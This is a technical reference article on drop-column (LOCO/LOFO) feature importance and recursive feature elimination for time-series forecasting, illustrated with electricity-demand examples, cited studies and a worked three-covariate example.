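# Leave-one-variable-out feature importance and recursive elimination in time-series forecasting

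## Forecasting models and the question of which inputs matter

Leave-one-variable-out feature importance measures how much one input contributes to a predictive model's accuracy. An analyst removes the input, retrains the model, and records how much the error rises on data held back from training. This score is also called LOCO (leave one covariate out), LOFO (leave one feature out) or drop-column importance. Recursive elimination repeatedly removes the input with the lowest score and recalculates the scores of the rest, and the order of removal ranks the inputs. Both procedures work on any kind of data, but time series need extra care because the observations are ordered and a forecaster doesn't have the later ones when making a forecast.

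### What goes into a forecast

A forecasting model is a function that takes a window of past values and returns predicted future values. Suppose a grid operator at midnight wants to predict electricity demand for each hour of the coming day, and has hourly records of past demand, temperature and wind generation. Demand is the *target*, the series the operator wants to predict. Temperature and wind generation are *covariates*, meaning input series other than the target's own past. Midnight is the *forecast origin*, the time when the operator makes the forecast, and the model may use only information available by then. The *horizon* is the number of time steps from the origin to the predicted value, here from 1 to 24. A *lag* is the value of a series a given number of steps before the origin, so lag 24 of temperature is the reading from the previous midnight.

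Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, study this day-ahead task and write the model as

$$\hat{y}_{t+1:t+H} = f(y_{t-L+1:t},\; x_{t-L+1:t},\; \hat{x}_{t+1:t+H};\; \theta).$$

Here $t$ is the forecast origin, $L$ the length of the past window and $H$ the longest horizon. The model receives past demand $y$, past covariates $x$ and forecasts $\hat{x}$ of the covariates for the coming day, and $\theta$ is the set of parameters adjusted in training. The models trained from scratch used a window of 168 hours, or one week. Temperature is a single variable but supplies 168 past readings and 24 forecasts, so deleting it removes all 192 numbers.

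### Covariates known in advance

The term $\hat{x}$ is there because covariates differ in when their values become available. At midnight, the operator knows which hours of the coming day fall on a holiday, but has metered wind generation only up to the forecast origin. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019) designed the neural network in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting* around this division, with "known" inputs that extend across the horizon and "observed" inputs that end at the origin. *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026) calls these "future-known" and "past-only" covariates, and *$t_0$* (2026) calls the forecast origin the "information cutoff".

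*LightGTS-Cov* (2026) treats historical weather as a past covariate and the weather forecast as a future-known covariate. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, however, and the textbook chapter *Causal models and predictors* warns against testing a demand model on the weather that actually occurred, since that weather isn't known when the demand forecast is made.

One dataset in the electricity benchmark shows the size of this effect. It comes from an anonymous North American utility, and temperature is its only covariate besides the calendar. Kaljevic and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2, a pretrained forecasting model, on it. Without the next day's temperatures, the model's average error was 63.15 units of demand. With the exact temperatures it was 45.32, an improvement of 28 per cent. They then added random noise to the temperatures, as large as the typical error of a standard statistical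 model of the temperature series, and the average error rose to 59.25. With noise five times larger it was 130.50, about twice the error without next-day temperatures. The exact figures should not be generalised, because the noise was independent from hour to hour, unlike real weather forecast errors, and a model trained on equally noisy temperatures would probably learn to give them less weight. Still, scoring temperature with its recorded values overstates the accuracy an operator could have gained from it.

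### Measuring the error

To say that forecasts got worse, an analyst needs a number for how bad they are. The *mean squared error* is the average of the squared differences between the actual and the predicted values:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2.$$

If three forecasts miss by 10, 20 and 60 megawatts, the mean squared error is (100 + 400 + 3,600) / 3, or about 1,367, and the largest miss accounts for nearly nine tenths of it. The mean absolute error, used for the temperature figures above, averages the sizes of the misses without squaring them and comes to 30. Much of the theory of variable importance uses squared error because the best possible forecast under squared error is simply the average value of the target given the inputs.

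The error has to be measured on data that was not used in training, because a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its training data that will not recur. Importance scores have to be computed on such data too. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which inputs of random noise looked important when researchers computed the scores on the training data.

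In forecasting, the held-out data must also come after the training data. Suppose the operator shuffled five years of hourly records and set aside a random fifth for testing. Most test hours would then be next to a training hour, and since demand changes little from one hour to the next, the model could do well by filling in gaps. It would also have learned from later years while being tested on earlier ones. A real forecast has neither advantage, so the measured error would be too low. Kaljevic and colleagues instead split each five-year dataset in time order, using about three and a half years for training, the next six months as validation data for choosing model settings, and the final year for testing. Forecasters often also repeat the test from successively later forecast origins, which is called rolling evaluation.

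### Information in the data and reliance in the model

"Which inputs matter?" can mean which variables in the data carry information about the target, or which variables a particular trained model uses. People easily confuse these two questions, and the answers can differ.

Suppose the operator has two thermometers, A and B, on the same roof, with readings that never differ by more than a tenth of a degree. Training happens to produce the model

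$$\hat{y} = 1000 + 15\,(18 - A) + 0 \cdot B,$$

so that each degree below 18 adds 15 megawatts to the forecast. When both thermometers read 8 degrees, the forecast is 1,150 megawatts. If B broke and reported 40 degrees, the forecast would still be 1,150. This model does not use B. But B carries practically the same information about demand as A does, and an operator who owned only B could train a model that was practically as accurate.

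Ewald and colleagues simulated a similar case in which they knew the true relationships. They generated 10,000 observations in which one variable, $X_4$, was a slightly noisy copy of another, $X_3$, and the target depended on $X_4$ and on an unrelated variable, $X_5$. They trained a linear model and a random forest (an average of many decision trees), and both explained more than 99 per cent of the variation in the test data. Shuffling the values of $X_3$ had little effect on either model's accuracy, presumably because both relied mainly on $X_4$. Models trained on $X_3$ alone nevertheless showed that it was informative.

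The same experiment also produced the opposite mismatch, in which the model used two variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that carried no information about the target. These variables were near-copies of each other, and the linear model had learned the term $0.36x_1 - 0.36x_2$, which is almost zero as long as the two move together. Shuffling either one broke that link and made the forecasts worse.

A model can also fail to use an informative input even when no other input duplicates it. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained forecasting models with a covariate that was a time-shifted copy of the target and so revealed its future exactly. With this covariate, random walks, whose steps can't be predicted from the past, should have become trivial to forecast. Chronos-2's error relative to that of a naive forecast fell only from 1.02 to 0.98.

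They found something similar in real data from two streamflow gauges about 100 miles apart on the Delaware River. Changes in water level take roughly 14 hours to travel between them. Adding the second gauge cut the error of a small linear model with 840 parameters by 24.2 per cent, and that of Chronos-2 by 5.9 per cent. The river result is weaker evidence than the random walks, because Chronos-2 started with the lower error and had less room to improve, and the two models ended with almost the same error. But judging the second gauge by Chronos-2's use of it would make it seem a minor input, when it clearly matters for forecasts 14 hours ahead.

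The distinction has several names. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call importance in the population that produced the data "intrinsic" and importance for a fitted prediction rule "extrinsic". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe it as the choice in their title and argue that the answer depends on what the user wants to know. An applicant refused a loan by a bank wants to know about that bank's model, including its quirks. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response is not interested in one model's quirks, since many models may fit the same measurements equally well.

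Their experiments support this. They compared two versions of Shapley values, a method that divides a prediction among the inputs. One version credits only inputs the model uses, and the other shares credit among correlated inputs. For loan applicants, changing the inputs that the first version ranked highest lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than changing those the second ranked highest. In a simulated drug response driven by 40 of 1,000 genes, the second version found more of those 40.

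A forecasting model's inputs nearly always include the target's own past, which already contains much of the information a covariate could add. Temperature and electricity demand both follow the seasons, so they would be correlated even if temperature added no information beyond last week's demand and the calendar. *Causal models and predictors* says that a useful predictor has to provide more information than the series itself already does. Correlation with the target is therefore a poor guide to whether a covariate will improve forecasts.

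### Refitting the model or leaving it fixed

Some methods for scoring inputs, including leave-one-variable-out, *refit* the model, which means training it again after the inputs have changed. Others use a *fixed model*, altering its inputs but not its parameters, for instance by shuffling the values of one variable.

Altering the inputs of a fixed model shows which variables that model relies on. In the thermometer example, shuffling A ruins the forecasts and shuffling B changes nothing, because the model relies on A and not B. Refitting without a variable tests whether the remaining data can replace it. If the operator deletes A and retrains, the new model can use B instead and forecast about as well as before, so A scores close to zero. A refit score therefore measures what a variable adds to the others, and correlated inputs can all score low.

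Importance scores from refitting still depend on the model, however. The chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* notes that they also reflect how the learning algorithm reacts to losing a column. Zhao and Williamson give an exact expression for this dependence under squared error. For example, if the best possible model has an error of 100 with a variable and 110 without it, the variable's true importance is 10. If the fitted models have errors of 104 and 118, the measured score is 14. The discrepancy of 4 is the excess error of the model without the variable (8) minus that of the model with it (4). The score is correct when the two excess errors are equal, even if neither model is ideal, and the discrepancy disappears as both models approach the best possible forecast. Zhao and Williamson's statistical guarantees assume independent observations, which hourly demand figures are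 not.

Importance scores from a fixed model can also describe the data, if the model is good enough. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, show that one Shapley-based score, computed without refitting, approaches a property of the population as the fitted model approaches the best possible one. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) goes further, treating fitted models in general as stand-ins for the process that generated the data, and most importance measures as ultimately meant to describe that process. That seems reasonable for a model that has learned most of what its inputs offer, but it would have failed for Chronos-2 on the random walks, where a fixed-model score would have rated a perfect predictor as nearly worthless.

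### What would happen if someone changed the variable

A third question, easy to confuse with the other two, is whether an input causes the outcome. Holding a flame to thermometer A would change the forecast but not the demand for electricity.

*Causal models and predictors* gives a more realistic example. A regression on a product's monthly figures associates each extra dollar of advertising with $48.77 of extra sales. The chapter cautions against planning the advertising budget from that number, since higher sales may fund more advertising. The regression is still a good forecasting tool for a firm that has already set its budget, because a relationship can be used for forecasting as long as it continues to hold, even if it isn't causal.

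A variable can have a large, reliable importance score and still have no effect on the target when someone intervenes on it, just as treating a symptom can leave the disease unchanged. Determining whether it has an effect requires an experiment or knowledge of the mechanism, as Ewald and colleagues note, in addition to scores computed from forecast errors.

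## Scoring a variable by deleting it and retraining

The leave-one-variable-out score of variable $j$ is the error of a model retrained without $j$, minus the error of the full model:

$$\text{score}_j = \text{Err}(\hat f_{-j}) - \text{Err}(\hat f).$$

Here $\hat f$ is the model trained on all the variables, and $\hat f_{-j}$ is the model trained by the same procedure without variable $j$. Both errors come from the same test data, which neither model was trained on. A positive score means the forecasts got worse without the variable.

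*Semi-knockoffs* (2026) spells out the calculation on $n$ test observations as

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(\hat f_{-j}(x_i^{-j}),\, y_i\big) - \ell\big(\hat f(x_i),\, y_i\big)\Big],$$

where $x_i^{-j}$ is the list of inputs without the $j$th and $\ell$ is a loss, meaning any measure of how bad one forecast is, such as the absolute or the squared miss. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes a software package for the statistical language R, also uses a broader name, WVIM (Williamson's variable importance measure), which covers sets of variables as well as single ones.

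### The original proposal

The chapter *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance* traces the first formal description of the method to Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*. Comparing a model with and without a variable is an older idea. *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest* (2020) points out that the t-test that regression software reports for each coefficient is equivalent to comparing the fit of the original regression with that of one re-estimated under a constraint. But the t-test relies on a linear model, and Lei, G'Sell and colleagues wanted a measure that would work with any prediction method, even a badly wrong one.

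They started from a single new observation, with inputs $X$ and outcome $Y$, and took the difference between the two absolute misses:

$$\Delta_j = |Y - \hat f_{-j}(X)| - |Y - \hat f(X)|.$$

Each test observation has its own $\Delta_j$, and the analyst has to summarise them. Suppose the full model misses demand by 10, 20 and 60 megawatts in three test hours, and a model retrained without wind generation misses by 12, 21 and 120. The differences are 2, 1 and 60, with a mean of 21 and a median of 2. Under mean squared error, the score would be 4,995 − 1,367 = 3,628, nearly all of it from the third hour.

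Lei, G'Sell and colleagues allowed either the mean or the median but thought the median might be more stable, because a few extreme errors can dominate a mean. In forecasting, that stability can be a drawback, because a variable that matters only in storms may have a median score near zero, and storms may be the hours the operator cares about most.

They tested the method on simulated data with 200 observations and 500 variables, of which only five affected the outcome. They trained a lasso, a linear regression with a penalty that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, on half the data. It kept 17 variables, the five relevant ones and 12 irrelevant ones. They then retrained without each of the 17 in turn and computed the median $\Delta_j$ on the other half. The intervals for the five relevant variables were well above zero, and those for the other 12 were around zero. This was a favourable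 case because all 500 variables were independent of one another.

The individual differences can also show where an input matters. In another simulation, some inputs affected the outcome over only half of their range, and the differences were clearly positive only in that half. An electricity forecaster could plot $\Delta_j$ against the hour of the day and might find that solar radiation matters only in daylight. But the guarantees that Lei, G'Sell and colleagues proved for their intervals assume independent observations, so they don't carry over directly to hourly data.

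### Squared error and the drop in R-squared

Under squared error the score has a convenient reading. *R-squared* is the share of the target's variance that the forecasts account for, or one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the target. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than always predicting the average. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, write the score for the best possible forecasts as

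$$\text{score}_j = \sigma^2\,(R^2 - R^2_{-j}),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the target. Dividing the score by $\sigma^2$ therefore gives the drop in R-squared. The division removes the units, so an analyst can compare a score for demand in megawatts with a score for a price in dollars.

For the best possible forecasts, written $\mu$ with the variable and $\mu_{-j}$ without it, the score also equals the average squared gap between the two forecasts:

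$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-\mu_{-j})^2] - \mathbb{E}[(Y-\mu)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(\mu-\mu_{-j})^2].$$

The smaller model's forecast error has two parts, $Y - \mu_{-j} = (Y - \mu) + (\mu - \mu_{-j})$. Squaring and averaging gives the sum of the full model's mean squared error, the average squared gap between the two forecasts, and twice the average product of the two parts. That product averages to zero because $\mu$ is the best possible forecast, so its errors average to zero whatever values the inputs take.

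Under squared error, deleting a variable raises the expected error of the best possible forecast by the average squared difference between the best forecasts with and without that variable. This average can't be negative, so deleting a variable can never improve the best possible forecast. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) extends this to other measures of accuracy. It defines importance as how much accuracy the best possible predictor loses without a variable, which is zero or more by construction.

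In *Forecasting Intraday USD/CAD Exchange Rate with News-Derived Monetary-Policy Signals*, Kodeih, Alnaggar and Cevik (2026) predicted the exchange rate between the US and Canadian dollars from market data and features computed from 927 news articles. They removed features in a preset order, retrained after each removal and recorded the change in R-squared since the previous step. R-squared fell the most, by 0.012, when they removed an indicator for hours with monetary-policy news.

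Their best model for forecasts one hour ahead had an R-squared of 0.915. Predicting that the rate would not change had an R-squared of 0.9988 and a typical error about an eighth as large. So the 0.012 measures what the indicator contributed to models that were less accurate than a no-change forecast. A model that started from the latest rate might gain more from the indicator, or nothing.

### Why a score can be negative

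A variable's score can fall below zero because fitted models are not the best possible ones. The negative score comes from the difference between the two models' excess errors, which Zhao and Williamson identified. Suppose a variable is pure noise, so its true importance is zero. The full model has fitted some chance patterns in the variable and has an excess error of 8, while the model without it has an excess error of 5. The variable's score is 5 − 8 = −3, and the forecaster is better off without it.

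Kodeih and colleagues found several variables with negative scores, meaning the model did better without them. Removing the count of all monetary-policy articles in the past 24 hours raised R-squared by 0.010, almost as much as the news-hour indicator had added. They attribute this to redundancy, because the model also had separate counts for the Federal Reserve and the Bank of Canada. The LOFO chapter suggests deleting variables with negative scores one at a time and rescoring the rest after each deletion, which is the idea behind recursive elimination.

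Verdinelli and Wasserman also give an estimate that can't be negative, the average squared gap between the two fitted models' predictions. For fitted models, this no longer equals the difference in errors. If removing a noise variable improves the forecasts, the squared gap still gives that variable positive importance because the predictions changed. The difference in errors is the safer choice for deciding whether to keep a variable.

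### Running the procedure

The LOFO chapter describes the basic algorithm, which on time-ordered data becomes:

1. Choose forecast origins for the test period and train the full model only on data from before each origin.
2. Record the full model's error over the test period.
3. Delete variable $j$ from the training and test data, repeat the training, and record the new error at the same origins.
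4. Subtract the first error from the second, put the variable back, and move on to the next one.

The chapter also allows dividing the errors instead of subtracting them, so that a score of 1.05 means the error rose by 5 per cent. Ratios and differences rank the variables in the same order because every variable is compared against the same full-model error.

Deleting a variable can change which forecast origins are usable. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning Models for Hourly Forecasting* (2026) uses readings from up to 24 hours earlier and drops the first rows of the series, where those readings don't exist. If only one variable reached back that far, deleting it would make those rows usable again, and the models with and without it would train on different periods. Fixing the list of usable rows before deleting anything prevents this.

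The smaller model should also follow the same retraining schedule as the full one. In *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* (2026), a neural network retrained every month made better forecasts than one trained once a year. An operator who retrains monthly should therefore score variables with monthly retraining.

Hyperparameters are settings that training does not adjust, such as the strength of the lasso's penalty or the minimum number of observations in each final branch of a decision tree. An analyst usually chooses them by trying several values on validation data. After deleting a variable, the analyst can keep the old settings or search again.

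Kodeih and colleagues kept their hyperparameters constant, whereas Lei, G'Sell and colleagues chose the lasso's penalty again after each deletion. Keeping the settings takes less computation and, according to the LOFO chapter, keeps the new models closer to the original one. But settings chosen for the full model may suit the smaller one badly, which raises the smaller model's excess error and makes the variable look more important than it is.

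Retuning the model after deleting a variable is the better way to decide which inputs to keep when there is time, because anyone who deployed the smaller model would tune it. The tuning has to use validation data from before the test period, or the test error will underestimate the error on new data.

**Random seeds.** Many training procedures involve chance, for instance in the starting parameters of a neural network, and a *seed* is the number that determines the random choices. The luck of one training run can be larger than the effect of a variable. The documentation for xplainfi, published by mlr-org, contains a striking example. It simulates 2,000 observations of

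$$y = 2x_1x_2 + x_3 + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has a variance of 0.25, and adds two further inputs that have nothing to do with $y$. All the inputs are independent with variance 1. The best possible mean squared error is 0.25, but the single training run of the full neural network ended with 1.64. Thirty runs without the first irrelevant input, all on the same data, had errors from 0.32 to 2.46. Their average was well below 1.64, so the irrelevant input scored −0.77. The score of $x_1$ was 2.80, when the ideal score is 4.

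More refits of the smaller models can't fix this, because it comes from the one poor run of the full model. That run lowers every variable's score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same but fewer scores are above zero. In a second experiment with three train-test splits and ten refits per split, the full model happened to train well on the first split, with an error of 0.35, and the irrelevant inputs scored +0.24 and +0.35.

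The remedy is to train the full model as many times as each reduced model and average the results for each. *Predicting Pattern Standard Deviation in Glaucoma* used ten runs for the full model and ten for each deletion. Kodeih and colleagues used a single fixed seed, which makes an experiment repeatable but doesn't remove the effect of chance, since the same seed leads to different random choices once a column is deleted.

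A variable can matter at one horizon and not at another. The upstream gauge on the Delaware River, for example, should help most with forecasts up to about 14 hours ahead. Averaging its score over a two-day forecast would hide much of this difference. The average would also depend mostly on the longest horizons, where errors are usually largest.

Kodeih and colleagues trained separate models for 1, 3, 8 and 24 hours ahead. At 1 and 3 hours, the early removals generally reduced the error. At the longer horizons, two of their three model types became increasingly sensitive to removals. Their published score for each feature pools all the horizons and model types, so it doesn't show these differences.

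When a covariate is itself a forecast, its score at long horizons also depends on how accurately it was forecast. *Graph Neural Networks and Spatial Information Learning for Post-Processing Ensemble Weather Forecasts* (2024), which measured importance by shuffling inputs instead of retraining, found that soil temperature became more important at longer lead times. It also cautions that an input can look unimportant because the weather model predicts it poorly. For example, wind speed may affect demand just as much in three days as it does tomorrow, and still score lower because its three-day forecast is less accurate.

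Scoring ten covariates by deletion requires 11 models, the full one and one without each covariate. With monthly retraining over a test year and five seeds, the analyst needs 11 × 12 × 5 = 660 training runs, or 2,640 with a separate model for each of four horizons. This amount of computation is the main reason for using substitutes that avoid retraining.

### What counts as one variable

A forecasting model rarely receives a series as a single column. *A Comparative Study of Machine Learning Models for Hourly Forecasting* uses 13 columns for each target series: five lags from 2 to 24 hours, plus the mean and standard deviation over the past 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours.

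Suppose the grid operator did the same with temperature and deleted only the reading from 6 hours earlier. The model would still have the readings from 3 and 12 hours earlier and the 6-hour average, so the error would hardly change. The operator could repeat this for all 13 columns, find 13 scores near zero, and wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't matter.

*Predicting Liver Stiffness Approximately 12 Months Ahead Using Serial Transient Elastography* (Lei, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a random forest to predict a patient's liver stiffness about a year ahead from 21 features, including the latest, first, mean and median of the earlier measurements. Deleting the median and retraining raised the mean absolute error in the 2023 test group by only 0.042 kilopascals, from 3.622. But 127 of the 178 patients in that group had just two earlier measurements, so their median was the same as their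 mean, which the model still had.

The measurement history was very informative. Using the latest measurement alone as the forecast gave an error of 2.964, lower than the full model's. Scoring the history as a whole would have required deleting all of its summaries together.

An analyst should delete the original series together with everything computed from it, including its lags, rolling averages and differences. Features that combine two series are easy to overlook. Kodeih and colleagues, for example, built an input by subtracting the sentiment of news about the Bank of Canada from the sentiment of news about the Federal Reserve. If an analyst deleted the Bank of Canada's sentiment but kept the Federal Reserve's sentiment and this input, a model could recover the deleted series by subtraction.

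Other measured series should stay in the inputs, even when they are correlated with the deleted one. Humidity often varies with temperature, but a separate instrument measures it, so its readings would still be available if the temperature feed stopped. The score should account for any help those readings give the retrained model.

Calendar variables need similar treatment. Forecasters often encode the hour of the day as a sine and a cosine so that 23:00 and midnight are close together, and *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting* (2019) treated such pairs as one variable. It also divided the target's own past into recent lags (1 to 3 hours) and distant ones (24, 48 and 168 hours), and found the recent group the most important of all. Splitting a series this way is reasonable when the question is how far back the inputs need to go, but the scores then apply to parts of the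 past, not to the whole series.

Deleting several columns together and refitting once is called group deletion, or leave-one-group-out importance. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) defines it with the same formula, replacing the single variable by a set $G$:

$$\text{score}_G = \text{Err}(\hat f_{-G}) - \text{Err}(\hat f).$$

One recommendation is to average the result over several train-test splits, which for a forecaster means several successive test periods. The Python package *lofo importance*, available on PyPI, can delete a named group of columns together. Its example shuffles the rows before splitting them, so a forecaster who copied it would test on hours surrounded by training hours. The largest possible group is all the covariates. The network in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels* had lower errors with its covariates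 than with past load alone on all three datasets tested.

A group's score is comparable with a single variable's score only if both deletions start from the same model. With the best possible forecasts, deleting a group raises the error at least as much as deleting any one of its members. Yet in the exchange-rate study, the group of news-timing features scored 0.0005, far less than the 0.012 for the news-hour indicator alone. The researchers deleted the group from the full model, but they deleted the indicator after removing other features.

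### Why filling in a column is a different operation

Keeping the trained model and overwriting the variable's column with zeros or its average takes less computation than retraining. The forecasting package macroforecast supports both retraining and overwriting in one function. If the user supplies a training routine, the function retrains without the variable and labels the result "refit". Otherwise it sets the column to zero in the fixed model and labels the result "prediction_drop", which the documentation describes as a diagnostic of the fixed model and not a true refit.

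The two thermometers from the previous section show the difference between overwriting a variable and retraining without it. The trained model, 1000 + 15(18 − A), does not use thermometer B. Setting A to zero makes every forecast 1,270 megawatts, as if it were freezing all year, and the error rises sharply. Setting A to its average also makes every forecast the same, though at a less extreme value. Retraining without A barely raises the error, because the new model can use B.

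The LOFO chapter also mentions replacing the column with a randomly shuffled copy and then retraining. This is closer to a real deletion because the model can no longer learn anything useful from the column. It also keeps the number of inputs the same, but the shuffling adds some randomness.

### A running example

The following example is this reference's own, and the later sections score it with other methods. Let $y$ be the next value of a series and let $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ be covariates whose values are available at the forecast origin, with

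$$y = 1.0\,x_1 + 0.8\,x_2 + 0.5\,x_3 + \text{noise}.$$

The inputs and the noise are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and are independent across time steps. $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.95, like readings from weather stations in neighbouring towns. $x_3$ is independent of both, and the noise is independent of all three inputs.

To remove the effects of luck and tuning, we assume that every model, before and after a deletion, makes the best possible forecast from its inputs. The full model then has a mean squared error of 1, the variance of the noise. Without $x_1$, the best forecast is $1.75x_2 + 0.5x_3$, with an error of 1.0975. Dividing each score (the increase in error) by 4.41, the variance of $y$, gives the drop in R-squared.

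| Deleted variable | Its coefficient | Error after refitting | Score | Drop in R-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1.0 | 1.0975 | 0.0975 | 0.022 |
| $x_2$ | 0.8 | 1.0624 | 0.0624 | 0.014 |
| $x_3$ | 0.5 | 1.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.057 |

The one-shot ranking, which orders the variables by their scores in the full model, puts $x_3$ first, $x_1$ second and $x_2$ last. However, $x_3$ has the smallest coefficient in the equation. The variable $x_1$ has twice the coefficient of $x_3$ but less than half its score.

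## Ranking variables by recursive elimination

A forecaster who followed the one-shot ranking and could keep only one of the three inputs would pick $x_3$ and get a mean squared error of 4.16. With $x_1$ alone, the error would be 1.31. The one-shot scores are correct, but each measures how much the error rises when one variable is deleted and the other two stay. They don't measure the effect of a second deletion, so recursive elimination scores the remaining variables again before choosing the next one to delete.

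### The algorithm

On time-ordered data the procedure has five steps:

1. Train the model on all $p$ variables and measure its error over a validation period that comes after the training data.
2. Compute the leave-one-variable-out score of every remaining variable over the same period, refitting the model once for each.
3. Permanently delete the variable with the lowest score, which may be negative.
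4. Take the model without that variable as the new full model, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until one variable is left.
5. Rank the variables by order of removal, with the last survivor first and the first deletion last.

As before, a "variable" is a whole series with its lags and summaries. As with tuning, the validation period has to come before the final test period.

In the running example, the first round gives the same scores as the one-shot ranking, and the procedure deletes $x_2$. The second round's results are very different.

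| Round | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Score of $x_3$ | Deleted | Error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0975 | 0.0624 | 0.2500 | $x_2$ | 1.0624 |
| 2 | 3.0976 | – | 0.2500 | $x_3$ | 1.3124 |

The final order is $x_1$, $x_3$, $x_2$, whereas the one-shot order was $x_3$, $x_1$, $x_2$.

The score of $x_1$ rises by a factor of more than 30 because $x_2$ is no longer there to replace it. The average value of $x_2$ for a given $x_1$ is $0.95x_1$, so deleting $x_2$ raises the coefficient of $x_1$ by $0.8 \times 0.95 = 0.76$, and the best forecast becomes $1.76x_1 + 0.5x_3$. Deleting $x_1$ now removes the term $1.76x_1$, whose variance is $1.76^2 = 3.0976$. The score of $x_3$ stays at 0.25 because $x_3$ is independent of the other two.

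In round 1, neither $x_1$'s score nor $x_2$'s included the information they share, because the model could get it from either one. In round 2 only $x_1$ could supply it, so $x_1$'s score included all of it. $x_2$ ranked last, even though it is nearly as good an input as $x_1$. If the procedure had deleted $x_1$ first, $x_2$ would have scored $1.75^2 = 3.0625$ in round 2. Ranking last therefore means that a variable added little to the ones still in the model when the procedure deleted it, not that it carries little information about the target.

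Each variable's score when it is removed is the difference between one model's error and the next, so the scores always sum to the variance of the target minus the full model's error. Here the scores are 0.0624 for $x_2$, 0.25 for $x_3$ and 3.0976 for $x_1$, whose removal leaves a model that always predicts the average. They sum to 3.41, which is the target's variance of 4.41 minus the full model's error of 1.

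### The number of fits

The first round takes $p + 1$ fits, one for the full model and one for each deletion. The next round takes $p - 1$, since its full model is one that the previous round already trained. The last round compares two variables and takes two fits. The total is

$$1 + p + (p-1) + \dots + 2 = \frac{p(p+1)}{2}.$$

That makes 6 fits for three variables, 91 for 13 and 1,225 for 49. The analyst then multiplies by the number of seeds and retraining dates. Scoring ten covariates once, with monthly retraining over a test year and five seeds, took 660 training runs. Eliminating them recursively takes 55 × 12 × 5 = 3,300. The fits within a round can run at the same time on different machines, but a round can't start until the previous one has finished.

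A model reused from the previous round had the lowest error of all the reduced models, and part of that may have been a lucky training run. That luck would raise every score in the next round equally, and an analyst who planned to stop once all the scores were positive would stop too early. Training the reused model again with new seeds removes this bias and requires only $p - 2$ more fits.

### What "recursive feature elimination" usually means

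Guyon, Weston and colleagues introduced the name "recursive feature elimination" in *Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* (2002). They had measurements of thousands of genes from a few dozen patients and wanted a small set of genes that could diagnose cancer. They trained a linear support vector machine, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Then they deleted the gene with the smallest squared weight, retrained, and repeated until no genes were left.

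Their procedure also updates the scores after each deletion, but it computes them from the model it has just trained, so it needs one fit per round, or about $p$ in total. Ranking the 2,000 genes in their colon cancer data took about 15 minutes on a Pentium processor. Retraining with each remaining gene left out in turn, in every round, would have taken 2,001,000 fits.

Guyon and colleagues justified the squared weight as an approximation to deletion. For a linear model with a quadratic training objective, it is proportional to the change in that objective when the weight is set to zero and the other weights stay fixed. It does not account for how the other weights would adjust. In the running example, the squared coefficients are 1, 0.64 and 0.25, so this criterion deletes $x_3$ first and $x_2$ second. Keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives an error of 1.25, compared with 1.06 for the top two variables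 under recursive elimination with refitting.

Many forecasting papers that use recursive feature elimination take importance scores from the fitted model. In *Analytics of Longitudinal System Monitoring Data for Performance Prediction*, Costello and Bhatele (2020) predicted how long jobs would run on a supercomputer from network activity in the five minutes before each job started. They trained an ensemble of decision trees, dropped the least important input and trained again. They scored each input by the total reduction in squared error from the splits that used it, which is a by-product of training.

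For electricity prices, *Bridging an energy system model with an ensemble deep-learning approach* (2024) did much the same with a random forest, which ranked demand first, ahead of wind generation forecasts and gas prices. That ranking reflects what the forest relied on, not how much accuracy it would lose if demand were deleted and the forest refitted. *Network-Level Travel Time Prediction Considering The Effects of Weather and Seasonality* (2026) started from 93 candidate variables and ranked them by their coefficients in a linear regression. Deleting each remaining variable in turn and refitting at every step would have taken 4,371 fits.

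Software encourages this usage. *Feature selection*, in the manual for the Python forecasting library skforecast, defines recursive feature elimination in terms of a fitted model's weights or importances, so a forecaster who calls the library's function gets the same kind of ranking as Guyon and colleagues.

Some studies score the variables only once. Ahn (2023), in *Performance Evaluation of a Feature-Importance-based Feature Selection Method for Time Series Prediction*, ranked the inputs of a model of drugstore sales by combining two importance measures, removed them one by one in that order, and called the removal recursive. *Data-driven Lake Water Quality Forecasting for Time Series with Missing Data* (2026) ranked 13 features, then trained a regression on the top one, the top two, and so on up to all 13.

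### Forecasting studies that rescore after each deletion

Few forecasting studies seem to run the full procedure, in which every round retrains the model without each remaining variable in turn and compares the errors on later data. Some recent work uses parts of it. *Robust Short-Term OEE Forecasting in Industry 4.0 via Topological Data Analysis* (2025) forecasts the effectiveness of factory equipment with a seasonal time-series regression. It removes inputs according to their p-values, refits the model, and repeats until all remaining inputs pass a significance threshold or the model reaches a minimum size.

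Like the t-test, these p-values in effect compare the model with and without each input, but they do so on the training data, so they measure loss of fit rather than loss of forecast accuracy.

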